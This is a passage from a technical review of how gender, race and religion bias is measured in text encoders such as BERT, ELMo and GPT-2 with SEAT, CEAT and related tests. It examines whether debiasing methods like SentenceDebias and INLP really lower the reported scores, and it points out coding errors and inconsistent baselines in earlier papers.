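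In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) found an error in the code behind these numbers. ELMo's software takes a list of words, but the SEAT program passed it each sentence as a single string. The software treated the string as a list of characters, so ELMo embedded letters instead of words. Correcting the error changed ELMo's score from −0.38 to 0.37 on Test 3 and from −0.38 to 1.38 on the career/family test with names (Test 6). A second research group had built on the same code and published scores with the same error.

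Husse and Spitz did not rerun Tests 4 and 5, so it's unclear whether ELMo's p-values now rise as they should. Either way, the original ELMo figures are no longer evidence that sibling tests disagree. The results for BERT, GPT and GenSen stand, because the error was in the handling of ELMo's input.

### Two explanations and a rule

May and her co-authors suggested two reasons for the disagreements. One is that the encoder may not represent the items in a set as a single concept. A test of science and gender averages over eight science words on the assumption that any other eight would give much the same result. But "This is [word]." may be a common sentence with one word and an odd one with another, and the encoder's output may reflect that difference as well as the word's meaning. The average then combines several effects, in a mix that changes with the word list or template.

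The other possible reason is that cosine similarity is a poor measure of relatedness in these encoders. This would also explain why tests on single words disagree, even though they use no templates.

These doubts led to their rule that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". All seven encoders had learned from ordinary text with nothing to control bias, so they had probably absorbed some. A low score could mean that the test had used the wrong words. ELMo is a good example, although May and colleagues could not have known it then. Its published career/family score showed no sign of the stereotype, but its corrected score was the highest of the five models that Husse and Spitz tested.

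May and colleagues also warn against treating the number of significant tests, or the average size of the significant scores, as an absolute measure of bias. Debiasing papers that rank methods by an average over several tests have the same problem. An average over six gender tests describes only those six word lists, and the disagreements in the 2019 results give little reason to expect a seventh test to match it.

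### Other sentences and other methods

Husse and Spitz compared four methods on eight tests. Two of the methods are versions of SEAT that use the same templates. One compares the vectors of whole sentences, as May and colleagues did, and the other compares only the vectors of the test words within those sentences.

Another method is the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan introduced in 2021. It replaces templates with real sentences from Reddit. For each word in a test, CEAT picks a random sentence that contains the word, takes the word's vector from that sentence, and calculates an ordinary effect size d. It repeats this 10,000 times with different sentences and combines the results in a weighted average:

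combined effect size = sum of (vᵢ × dᵢ) / sum of vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size from sample i. The weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of the within-sample and between-sample variances, so more precise samples count for more. CEAT therefore doesn't depend on one choice of template, but it does depend on how people write on Reddit. With so many samples, almost any score is statistically significant. Husse and Spitz found only two CEAT scores that weren't significant, both for gender in the language model BLOOM. Even a score of 0.02 for BERT on a test about diseases was significant.

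The fourth method, from Kurita and colleagues, uses probabilities instead of cosines. BERT can estimate which word fills a blank, so the tester hides "orchid" in "The orchid is filthy" and records the probability that BERT gives it. The tester then hides "filthy" as well and records the probability of "orchid" again as a baseline. The ratio of the two shows how much "filthy" raises or lowers the probability of "orchid". Repeating this for insects and for other adjectives gives an effect size similar to WEAT's.

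All four methods gave undebiased BERT different scores on the names and terms versions of the same test:

| Method | Career / family, names | Career / family, terms | Race, names | Race, terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, sentence vectors | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.68 | −0.09 |
| SEAT, word vectors | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.45 |
| CEAT | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Probabilities | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

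Names gave the higher score in every row of this table. If a researcher debiased BERT and then found a higher score with names than with terms, the result would look like the failures of Hard-Debias on word vectors, but BERT already scores higher with names on these tests before any debiasing. Terms scored higher on a test of gender and occupations, where CEAT gave BERT 0.40 with names and 0.94 with terms.

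The two versions of SEAT should agree more closely than any other pair of methods, since they differ only in which vector they take from the same sentence. Across the eight tests, their scores correlated at 0.84 in ELMo but −0.44 in BERT. Eight tests are too few for a precise correlation, but a negative value for two such similar methods is a bad sign. They disagreed most on two tests of stereotypes about white men and Black women. On one, BERT scored −0.53 with sentence vectors and 1.49 with word vectors.

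Even the same method can give different results when different researchers run it. On the career/family test, BERT's score was −0.34 in the original SEAT work and 1.05 in Husse and Spitz's. Husse and Spitz describe their BERT results as only slightly different from the originals, but the difference on this test is large. They suggest that cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model caused the differences.

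Overall, they conclude more hopefully that published results agree better once the coding errors are removed. ELMo's results support this, since it scored 1.38 on the career/family test using SEAT with sentence vectors, 1.41 using SEAT with word vectors and 1.43 using CEAT. BERT's results support it much less.

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) supports the concern about templates. It measured gender bias in how BERT-large treats character traits, using both direct and indirect templates. The score for empathy was 2.49 with indirect templates and 0.07 with direct ones, and for resourcefulness it was 2.06 and 0.17. The direct templates alone would have suggested no bias in these traits. By contrast, cutting the list of gendered word pairs from 94 to 7 changed the results only slightly.

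### Anisotropy and whitening

The other possible cause of the disagreement is cosine similarity, because anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into similar directions, makes cosines differ little from one another. The cosines between random pairs of GPT-2 embeddings have a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a WEAT on GPT-2 depends on differences in the third decimal place.

Crowding alone would hardly affect d. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a long vector m, which all words share, and a short deviation u at right angles to it. A word's association is then approximately

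s(w, A, B) ≈ u_w · (ū_A − ū_B) / ‖m‖² + constant

where ū_A and ū_B are the average deviations of the attribute words. The shared vector shrinks all associations by the same factor, and the constant is the same for every target word. Neither changes d.

The distortion comes from deviations that vary much more in some directions than in others. Take two words in X with deviations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two words in Y with deviations (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The second number separates the two sets perfectly, while the first is large but unrelated to the difference between them. If the direction from B to A is (0.2, 1), the associations are proportional to 3 and −1 in X, and to 1 and −3 in Y, which gives an effect size d of 0.89. Dividing the first number by ten in every vector, including the attributes, changes the associations to 1.02 and 0.98 in X, and −0.98 and −1.02 in Y, which raises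 d to 2.00. In other cases the large component lines up with the difference between the sets, and rescaling it lowers d.

Whitening does this rescaling in every direction at once. Ono and colleagues applied a form called ZCA whitening in four steps:

1. Collect up to 100,000 embeddings from a large sample of Wikipedia text, and calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions are correlated.
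2. Factor the matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are uncorrelated directions, and Λ lists the variance along each of them.
3. Calculate W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which shrinks directions with a large variance and stretches those with a small one. The small number ε, here 0.001, prevents extreme stretching where the variance is almost zero.
4. Replace the embedding x of each test word with z = W(x − μ), then run WEAT as usual.

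Many transformations equalize the variances. ZCA is the one that moves the embeddings least, on average, from their original positions.

Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening. The models were GloVe, word2vec, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained relative of BERT), and versions of BERT and RoBERTa given extra contrastive training, which spreads embeddings more evenly. For the five models whose word vectors depend on context, they averaged each word's vector over up to 20 sentences. Whitening lowered the mean cosine to 0.04 or less in every model.

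Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being significant and 10 became significant, so 31% changed status. Another seven stayed significant but moved by more than 0.5. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were on the race tests. Four of the 10 that gained it were on tests with no social content, which compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons.

The two sibling tests that had disagreed in 2019 gave these scores:

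| Model | Mathematics, science: before | Mathematics, science: after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.28, 1.09 | 1.27, 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| word2vec | 0.97, 1.14 | 0.09, 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 1.54, 0.48 | 1.51, 1.15 | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa | 0.03, −0.28 | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | −0.58, −0.54 | 0.69, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| BERT, contrastive | 0.47, 0.59 | 1.18, 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
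| RoBERTa, contrastive | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Before whitening, BERT again had a strong association for mathematics and a much weaker one for science. May and colleagues had used a larger version of BERT with template sentences, so the disagreement is not limited to one model size or one set of templates. Whitening closed two thirds of the gap between the two scores and made both significant, which suggests that uneven variance caused much of the gap.

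In the other six models, the two tests were already close, and whitening widened the gap in five of them. The average gap barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.27. Whitening therefore reduced the worst disagreement but did not make these sibling tests more consistent in general.

In the race tests, the choice of names may affect scores more than the choice of pleasant and unpleasant words. Tests 4 and 5 use the same names with different pleasant and unpleasant words, and before whitening their scores were within 0.21 of each other in all seven models. Test 3 uses a different, longer list of names, and its scores differed from those of Test 4 by as much as 0.64. BERT, for example, scored 0.55 on Test 3, 1.19 on Test 4 and 1.18 on Test 5.

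### Does whitening give a truer score?

Using cosine similarity on unwhitened embeddings probably distorts GPT-2's bias scores. Ono and colleagues compared cosine similarity with people's ratings of how related two words are. Whitening raised GPT-2's correlation with the ratings from 0.263 to 0.620 on the WordSim-353 list of word pairs, and from 0.097 to 0.411 on the stricter SimLex-999 list. It also changed GPT-2's score on the instruments and weapons test from −0.87, which associates weapons more strongly with pleasantness, to 1.05, which is in line with what psychologists find in people.

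The evidence is much weaker for word2vec. Its embeddings were already spread out, with a mean cosine of 0.059, and whitening changed its agreement with human ratings by less than 0.03 in either direction. Whitening still cut its mathematics/arts score from 0.97 to 0.09, and the ratings give no reason to think the lower score is more accurate. In the contrastive version of RoBERTa, whitening reduced the instruments and weapons score from 1.47 to 0.15, almost erasing an association that the model should have.

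Whitening may also amplify noise, because it gives nearly every direction the same influence, including directions in which the embeddings hardly vary. The result also depends on the text used to estimate the covariance and on the value of ε, and Ono and colleagues did not test other choices of either. They recommend reporting the scores before and after whitening side by side, which seems right because a stereotype that appears in both sets of scores is better supported than one that appears in only one.

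The 12 results that lost significance when the geometry was corrected also weaken the part of May and colleagues' rule that treats a significant score as evidence of bias. BERT's score on race Test 4, for example, fell from 1.19 to 0.31. If a correction can remove a significant score, that score is not secure evidence that bias is present.

### Comparing the gap before and after

A recent encoder for matching people with jobs shows why the starting point matters. *Unified Work Embeddings* (De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte, 2025) describes further training a general-purpose encoder, MPNet, on job titles, skills and vacancy texts, without trying to debias it. The researchers then ran two gender tests with the same male and female sentences. One was the term version of the standard career/family test (Test 6b), and the other used real engineering and arts job titles, such as "engine designer"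 and "sculptor", from a European classification of occupations.

| Encoder | Career / family | Engineering / arts job titles |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, before the extra training | 0.388 | 1.160 |
| After, final model | 0.392 | 1.570 |
| After, variant with ordinary cosine similarity | 0.342 (not significant) | 1.508 |

The final model compares texts piece by piece instead of taking one cosine between two vectors, so the variant in the last row is the fairer comparison with MPNet. The job-title test found a significant gender bias in that variant, but the career/family test did not. The career/family score had fallen by less than 0.05, just enough to lose significance, while the job-title score had risen by about 0.35. De Lange and colleagues rightly treat the career/family result as a failure to detect bias, not as evidence that there is none.

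The two scores differ by 1.17 on the retrained variant, but they already differed by 0.77 on MPNet, so the training accounts for only about a third of the gap. Someone who tested only the retrained variant might attribute all of it to the training. Likewise, a gap between sibling tests after debiasing has to be compared with the gap before it, and both have to be measured with the same words, templates, type of vector and code. A "before" score copied from another paper can differ from a newly measured one by more than most debiasing methods change it, as the BERT scores of −0.34 and 1.05 show.

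In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) debiased BERT by training it further. Its score on the version of the career/family test that uses terms rose from 0.108 to 0.283, which on its own looks like a failure. But its score on the version that uses names fell from 0.477 to 0.429, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.37 to 0.15. The two versions agreed better after debiasing, but BERT didn't look much less biased on either. These figures need some caution because the same table pairs a positive score of 0.72 with a p-value of 0.63, which this kind of test cannot produce.

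It also helps to know how much the gap between two sibling tests would vary with a different choice of words. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used WEAT to follow gender stereotypes in historical Japanese text. It recalculated each year's score on 1,000 random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping, to get a range of scores. Debiasing researchers could resample the word lists in the same way before and after debiasing, and check whether the gap changed by more than the choice of words alone would explain.

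## Two projection methods on six gender tests

SentenceDebias and INLP (iterative nullspace projection) extend projection debiasing from tables of word vectors to sentence encoders such as BERT. Both methods learn a bias subspace from example sentences and remove it from every sentence vector the encoder produces. Two research groups published separate scores for all six gender tests, so the paired tests can be compared before and after projection. In one case, debiasing with gender words also removed most of the association with names. In several others, the score on one test fell while the score on the other test in the pair hardly changed.

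### How SentenceDebias works

In a table of word vectors, "he" and "she" have one vector each, so ten word pairs give ten differences. BERT's vector for a sentence depends on every word in it, and the number of possible sentences with "he" is unlimited. Liang and colleagues assumed that all sentences nevertheless share a single gender subspace, and estimated it from many examples. Their method has four steps:

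1. Choose word pairs that differ only in gender. They used the same ten pairs as Bolukbasi and his co-authors, including one pair of names, John and Mary.
2. Find ordinary sentences that contain one of the words, and write a second version of each with the other word of the pair. "The boy is coding" becomes "The girl is coding". The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews.
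3. Encode both versions of every sentence, and use principal component analysis to find the k directions, v₁ to v_k, in which the versions differ most.
4. Subtract from each new sentence vector h its components along those directions:

ĥ = h − (h · v₁) v₁ − … − (h · v_k) v_k

The third step works only if the program compares the male and female versions of the same sentence. But the formula in the paper subtracts the average of all male sentences from each male sentence, and the average of all female sentences from each female one. Suppose the male versions have vectors (1, t) and the female versions (−1, t), where t depends on the topic. Subtracting the group averages leaves only the variation in t, so the first principal component would be the topic. Subtracting the midpoint of each male-female pair leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first principal component is gender. The formula is probably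 a notation error, because the method is meant to extend Hard-Debias, which compares the words within each pair.

SentenceDebias has no "equalize" step, because nobody can list all the sentence pairs that would need it. It therefore lacks the guarantee that Hard-Debias gives for equalized words. "This is a man." and "This is a woman." no longer differ along v₁ to v_k, but they can still differ in other directions, so even a test with gender words can still give a nonzero score. The method also changes sentences that are about gender, such as "she gave birth to me", because a program cannot easily separate them from neutral ones. Debiasing also lowered BERT's accuracy in classifying film reviews from 92.7% to 89.1%.

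### SentenceDebias on BERT and ELMo

These are the scores that Liang and her co-authors' method produced on BERT:

| Test | Topics | Men and women as | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Career / family | Names | 0.477 | −0.096 |
| 6b | Career / family | Terms | 0.108 | −0.437 |
| 7 | Mathematics / arts | Terms | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| 7b | Mathematics / arts | Names | 0.254 | 0.194 |
| 8 | Science / arts | Terms | 0.399 | −0.075 |
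| 8b | Science / arts | Names | 0.636 | 0.540 |

Five of the six scores moved closer to 0. In the science/arts tests, the score fell nearly to 0 with gender words but by only 15% with names. Both tests use the same science and arts words, so only the words for men and women can explain the difference. The two scores were 0.24 apart before debiasing and 0.62 apart after, so most of the final gap is new.

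The career/family tests showed the opposite pattern, so names are not always the harder case. The score with names fell almost to 0, while the score with terms went from 0.108 to −0.437, which links careers more with women than with men. All of these scores should be read with caution because they are reported without p-values. The paper's text also gives 0.542 as the starting score on Test 7, but only the table's 0.253 fits the reported average of 0.354.

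Liang and colleagues also debiased three versions of BERT, each first trained on a specific task, and estimated a new subspace for each version. One was trained on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Before debiasing, this version scored −0.584 on the mathematics test with terms and −0.581 on the mathematics test with names. SentenceDebias changed the first score to −0.083 and the second to −0.629. Because the two scores were almost identical before debiasing, their starting points cannot explain why they ended so far apart. The same projection changed the score on the science test with terms from −0.087 to 0.716.

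Across ELMo and the four versions of BERT, 18 of the 30 scores moved closer to 0. In the version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the average absolute score rose from 0.18 to 0.22.

On ELMo, the average fell only from 0.345 to 0.333, and no score moved by more than about 0.08. But these scores may not describe ELMo properly, because its starting score on Test 6 was −0.380, which matches the −0.38 that the faulty SEAT program had produced by feeding ELMo letters instead of words. If the same error affected the debiasing experiment, the ELMo results are weak evidence about projection.

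Liang and colleagues found that more varied sentences gave a better subspace. Simple templates like those in SEAT lowered BERT's average score from 0.354 to 0.298, while natural sentences lowered it to 0.256, even though the simple templates more closely resemble the test's own sentences. In the version of BERT trained on film reviews, the average also tended to fall as the researchers used more of their 13,750 Wikipedia sentences, or spread 1,080 sentences over more kinds of text. In the QNLI version, the gain from extra sentences soon levelled off, although the results became more stable. The difference between natural sentences and simple templates is small, and without separate scores for the simple templates, it's unclear whether variety lowered most scores a little or one score a lot.

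### INLP and a survey of four encoders

INLP, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds the subspace with a classifier. In the version that Meade and colleagues used for their survey, the classifier looks at a sentence vector x and predicts whether the sentence contains a male word, a female word or neither. It does this by multiplying x by a matrix of weights, W, with one row for each class. INLP then removes everything in x that W responds to:

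x′ = x − W⁺Wx

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for any matrix. After this step Wx′ is 0 for every sentence, so the classifier can no longer separate the classes. A new classifier may still predict gender from other directions, so INLP trains another classifier on the new vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats.

Meade and colleagues ran 80 rounds for BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, and RoBERTa, but only ten for GPT-2, which became unstable with more. Each round removes at most three directions, so 80 rounds can remove up to 240 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors.

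The survey compares five debiasing methods on these four encoders. Two of the methods retrain the encoder, and a later section covers them. A third, Self-Debias, changes the probabilities of the words a model generates but not its embeddings, so association tests cannot measure its effect. For the remaining two, SentenceDebias and INLP, the researchers used 57 pairs of gender words, such as "actor" and "actress", and a 2.5% sample of English Wikipedia. They trained INLP on 10,000 sentences per class. The pairs include no given names, so the tests with names check whether debiasing carries over to words outside these pairs.

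In this table, † marks scores that were significant at the 0.01 level:

| Encoder | 6, names | 6b, terms | 7, terms | 7b, names | 8, terms | 8b, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.931† | 0.090 | −0.124 | 0.937† | 0.783† | 0.858† |
| BERT, INLP | 0.317 | −0.354 | −0.258 | 0.105 | 0.187 | −0.004 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.350 | −0.298 | −0.626 | 0.458† | 0.413 | 0.462† |
| ALBERT | 0.637† | 0.151 | 0.487† | 0.956† | 0.683† | 0.823† |
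| ALBERT, INLP | 0.574† | −0.068 | −0.186 | 0.566† | 0.161 | 0.518† |
| ALBERT, SentenceDebias | 0.490† | −0.026 | −0.032 | 0.489† | 0.431 | 0.647† |
| RoBERTa | 0.922† | 0.208 | 0.979† | 1.460† | 0.810† | 1.261† |
| RoBERTa, INLP | 0.812† | 0.059 | 0.604† | 1.407† | 0.812† | 1.246† |
| RoBERTa, SentenceDebias | 0.755† | 0.068 | 0.869† | 1.372† | 0.774† | 1.239† |

INLP lowered all four of BERT's large scores, and none stayed significant. Three of the four came from tests that use names, although the debiasing list contained no names. This is the best evidence in the survey that the effect of projection can carry over from gender words to names.

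The training sentences may explain why INLP did better here than SentenceDebias. SentenceDebias compares two versions of the same sentence, so any name in it appears in both and has little effect on the subspace. INLP trains a classifier on different sentences. A Wikipedia sentence with "he" often also names a man or mentions a typically male occupation, and the classifier can use those clues too. INLP then removes them along with the gender words.

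INLP also removed more of what BERT needs to predict text than SentenceDebias did. BERT's perplexity, which rises as its predictions get worse, went from 4.47 to 6.15 with INLP but only to 4.48 with SentenceDebias. After further training on a standard set of language tasks, however, BERT did almost as well with INLP as without it, averaging 76.8 compared with 77.7.

SentenceDebias lowered all six of BERT's scores by similar amounts, between 0.37 and 0.58. The four scores that started high ended closer to 0, while the two that started near 0 ended well below it. On Test 7 the score went from −0.124 to −0.626, so BERT now associated mathematics more with women than with men, relative to the arts. The gap between the scores on the two mathematics tests barely changed, from 1.06 to 1.08.

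The score of −0.626 has no † because the permutation test looks for associations in one direction only, so a negative score can never be significant, however large it is. On Test 7b, which uses the same mathematics and arts sentences as Test 7, a score of 0.458 was significant. A test that looked in both directions would very probably have flagged −0.626 too. Scores such as 0.090 and −0.124 are much more likely to be noise, and small changes in them are not worth interpreting.

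The results on ALBERT repeat the pattern that Gonen and Goldberg found in word vectors. Before debiasing, two of the three tests with terms and all three tests with names were significant. After debiasing with either projection method, no test with terms was significant, but all three tests with names still were.

Neither method changed RoBERTa's scores much, except that INLP lowered the mathematics test with terms from 0.979 to 0.604. INLP left the science test with terms almost unchanged, at 0.812 compared with 0.810. The two tests share most of their words, but the projection rule could produce this result if the difference between mathematics and arts words lay partly in the removed directions and the difference between science and arts words did not. The associations in the science test may also have shrunk without changing the score, since the effect size doesn't depend on their scale.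 The tests with names changed little, with 7b going from 1.460 to 1.407 and 8b from 1.261 to 1.246.

None of GPT-2's scores was significant before debiasing. INLP changed each score by at most about 0.03, while SentenceDebias raised the average absolute score from 0.113 to 0.251. Meade and colleagues question SEAT's reliability because it failed to find bias in the original GPT-2. GPT-2's scores therefore cannot show whether either method worked.

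### Why BERT starts at 0.477 in one paper and 0.931 in the other

Both papers used the same base version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, but their starting scores differ:

| Test | SentenceDebias paper | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 6, names | 0.477 | 0.931 |
| 6b, terms | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| 7, terms | 0.253 | −0.124 |
| 7b, names | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| 8, terms | 0.399 | 0.783 |
| 8b, names | 0.636 | 0.858 |
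| Average of absolute values | 0.354 | 0.620 |

The most likely cause is a difference in pooling, the step that turns BERT's many vectors into one vector per sentence. Liang and colleagues used BERT's "pooled output", which is the vector of the special marker at the start of the sentence after it passes through one more layer. Meade and colleagues averaged the last-layer vectors of all the word pieces when they estimated the subspaces for SentenceDebias and INLP. They presumably scored the tests on the same kind of average, because it makes sense to subtract a subspace only from the kind of vector used to estimate it.

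Using a different vector can change a score this much. When Husse and Spitz switched from sentence vectors to the vectors of the test words, BERT's score on Test 6 fell from 1.05 to 0.47. Dividing by n rather than n − 1 cannot explain the difference, because it changes a score based on 128 sentences by less than half a percent. The unusual denominator in the survey's formula might contribute, if the program that computed the scores uses it.

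The difference is large enough to reverse a comparison between papers. BERT averages 0.434 after SentenceDebias in the survey, higher than the 0.354 for untreated BERT in the SentenceDebias paper. A reader who took the "before" score from the SentenceDebias paper and the "after" score from the survey would conclude that the method had increased bias.

Pooling also affects a comparison in the SentenceDebias paper. The paper reports an average score of 0.861 when BERT's word vectors are debiased one at a time and then averaged into sentence vectors, compared with 0.354 for the pooled output. It concludes that debiasing the words is not enough to debias the sentence. But averaging gave 0.620 in the survey without any debiasing, so part of the difference probably comes from pooling.

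### What the average over six tests hides

Debiasing papers usually rank methods by the average of the absolute scores. In the survey, BERT and ALBERT start with almost the same average, 0.620 and 0.623, and INLP lowers both. Splitting the averages into tests with names and tests with terms reveals two different outcomes:

| Encoder | Three tests with names | Three tests with terms | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
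| BERT | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| BERT, INLP | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| ALBERT | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| ALBERT, INLP | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| ALBERT, SentenceDebias | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa, INLP | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa, SentenceDebias | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

On BERT, nearly all of INLP's improvement came from the tests with names. On ALBERT, scores fell by about two thirds on the tests with terms and about a third on the tests with names. SentenceDebias lowered BERT's overall average by 0.186 but raised its average on the tests with terms, mainly because the score on Test 7 moved five times as far below 0.

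Keeping the signs does not solve the problem, because positive and negative scores cancel out. After INLP, BERT's scores range from −0.354 to 0.317, but their average is −0.001, which looks like a perfect result.

Another drawback of absolute values is that noise alone keeps their average above 0. If an unbiased encoder's scores were normally distributed around 0, their absolute values would average about 0.8 times the standard deviation. With the standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.5 estimated earlier for tests of this size, that average would be between 0.14 and 0.40. BERT's average of 0.20 after INLP is in that range, so it is consistent with either no gender bias on these topics or moderate biases in opposite directions.

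### Two recent methods

Evaluations of newer debiasing methods still use SEAT, but their main comparisons rely on averages. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) edits the encoder's weights directly. The method hides the pronoun in sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best [blank] could" and calculates how each weight would have to change to make "she" or "he" more likely. A small network condenses the difference into a single number and learns the corresponding weight change. Adding a suitable multiple of that change to the weights gives the debiased model.

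Drechsel and Herbold list the score on every SEAT test in an appendix, but they compare GRADIEND with other methods using averages over the tests and rankings based on them. GRADIEND lowered the gender average from 0.61 to 0.51 in a smaller version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, but the average for the large version rose from 0.52 to 0.55. The 95% intervals they calculated by resampling are wide. For the smaller version, they are 0.61 ± 0.29 before GRADIEND and 0.51 ± 0.19 after. Drechsel and Herbold conclude that the benefit of earlier methods is less clear than the survey had suggested. Combining GRADIEND with INLP gave the best average rank across seven models, but a rank does not show how much better one method did than another, or on which tests.

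In an additional experiment, Drechsel and Herbold trained the large version of RoBERTa, without any debiasing, on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about which noun a pronoun refers to. Its gender average dropped from 0.628 to 0.095. But RoBERTa had apparently not learned the task. It got 63.46% of 104 questions right, the same share as 13 of the other 19 trained models in the experiment, and two more got 36.54%, the share those models got wrong. These scores would be expected if each model gave the same answer to every question. RoBERTa's low gender average may mean that the training had erased useful differences between sentences, in which case it isn't evidence of a fairer encoder.

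RobustDebias (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) trains the encoder further on sentences that mention people's gender, race or religion, with the word for the group hidden. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so common kinds of sentence count most. RobustDebias automatically sorts the sentences into groups and trains on the largest errors in each group. BERT's average gender score on SEAT was 0.62 after ordinary training and 0.25 after RobustDebias, and RoBERTa's was 0.94 and 0.49. When the researchers added many sentences about age, body type and ability, BERT's average with RobustDebias was 0.58.

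After ordinary training on about 157,000 sentences, the BERT baseline averaged 0.62 for gender, 0.62 for race and 0.49 for religion. These match the survey's averages for the untreated BERT to two decimals, which is puzzling because further training usually changes such scores.

Gandhi and colleagues report only one SEAT average per category. They acknowledge that RobustDebias may do badly on some of the word lists but do not identify which. If their gender average of 0.25 covers the usual six tests, it could come from six scores of 0.25, or from five scores of 0 and one of 1.5.

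## Race and religion: debiasing that barely moved the scores

SentenceDebias moved each of BERT's six gender scores by at least 0.37. When Meade and colleagues used it to remove racial bias from the same encoder, none of the seven race scores moved by more than 0.026. INLP had more effect, but it raised four of the scores and lowered only three. The debiasing word lists are a plausible cause because they were short and contained no names, but Meade and colleagues' religion results and later work with other methods suggest that the lists were only part of the problem.

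### Seven race tests on BERT

As before, † marks scores that were significant at the 0.01 level:

| Test | Groups appear as | Before | SentenceDebias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Names | 0.778† | 0.776† | 0.799† |
| 4 | Names | 0.901† | 0.902† | 0.976† |
| 5 | Names | 0.887† | 0.891† | 1.039† |
| 3b | Terms | 0.469† | 0.451† | 0.370† |
| 5b | Terms | 0.539† | 0.513† | 0.432† |
| ABW-1 | See below | −0.079 | −0.067 | 0.295 |
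| ABW-2 | See below | 0.690† | 0.684† | 0.565† |
| Average of absolute values | | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.639 |

May and colleagues made one version of the "angry black woman" test with given names and one with group terms, but the labels ABW-1 and ABW-2 do not show which is which.

INLP lowered scores by about a fifth on both tests that use terms and raised them on all three tests that use names. The average score rose slightly, but without ABW-1 it would have fallen by 0.014.

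SentenceDebias had just as little effect on ALBERT, where no race score moved by more than 0.02. The simplest explanation is that SentenceDebias barely changed the differences these tests measure. The associations could also have shrunk by a common factor, which would leave the effect size unchanged because it ignores scale.

### Names, terms and shared words

Both methods used six sets of three words to represent race, such as black–caucasian–asian and africa–america–china. None of these words is a given name, whereas Tests 3, 4 and 5 use names such as Adam and Jamel. The gender tests on word vectors had the same mismatch.

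The mismatch cannot be the whole cause, because SentenceDebias lowered scores on the two tests with group terms by only 4% and 5%. The list may also describe race poorly. Half of its sets name places, and replacing "Africa" with "America" in a Wikipedia sentence usually changes where something happened, not anyone's race. "Black" and "white" can also refer to colour rather than race.

Religion allows a cleaner check because the debiasing list and the tests share most of their words. The list has six sets, such as synagogue–church–mosque and rabbi–priest–imam. It includes five of the six Christian terms in the tests, five of the six Jewish terms and four of the six Muslim terms. One of the two missing Muslim terms differs only in spelling ("koran" in the tests, "quran" in the list).

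These are the religion scores before and after SentenceDebias. A positive score means the encoder associates the Christian terms more strongly with favourable words.

| Encoder | Religion-1 (Muslim) | Religion-1b (Jewish) | Religion-2 (Muslim) | Religion-2b (Jewish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.744† → 0.728† | −0.067 → 0.003 | 1.009† → 0.985† | −0.147 → 0.038 |
| ALBERT | 0.203 → 0.245 | −0.117 → −0.087 | 0.848† → 0.462† | 0.555† → 0.170 |
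| RoBERTa | 0.132 → 0.002 | 0.018 → −0.088 | −0.191 → −0.516 | −0.166 → −0.477 |
| GPT-2 | −0.332 → −0.438 | −0.271 → −0.429 | 0.617† → 0.900† | 0.286 → 0.421† |

BERT's two large scores, both showing bias against Muslim terms, fell by only about 2%, so sharing vocabulary between the debiasing data and the tests is not enough to ensure a large drop. SentenceDebias did reduce measured religious bias in ALBERT, where the Religion-2 score fell by almost half and the Religion-2b score was no longer significant. In GPT-2, the same two scores rose.

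INLP lowered all four of BERT's religion scores by between 0.13 and 0.27. The two Muslim scores started high and fell towards 0, to 0.473 and 0.787. The two Jewish scores started just below 0 and moved further from it, to −0.301 and −0.280. Because these changes partly offset each other, the average absolute score fell only from 0.492 to 0.460.

### Three groups in too few directions

Gender debiasing compared two groups, but the race and religion lists each compare three. The differences between three group averages can span two dimensions, and the strongest direction within them may not be the one a given test measures.

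Suppose the averages for Black, white and Asian words lie at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The averages vary more along the second axis, so that axis is the first principal component. Removing it brings the Asian average level with the other two but leaves the Black and white averages as far apart as before. All seven race tests compare only Black and white people, so none of them would detect the change.

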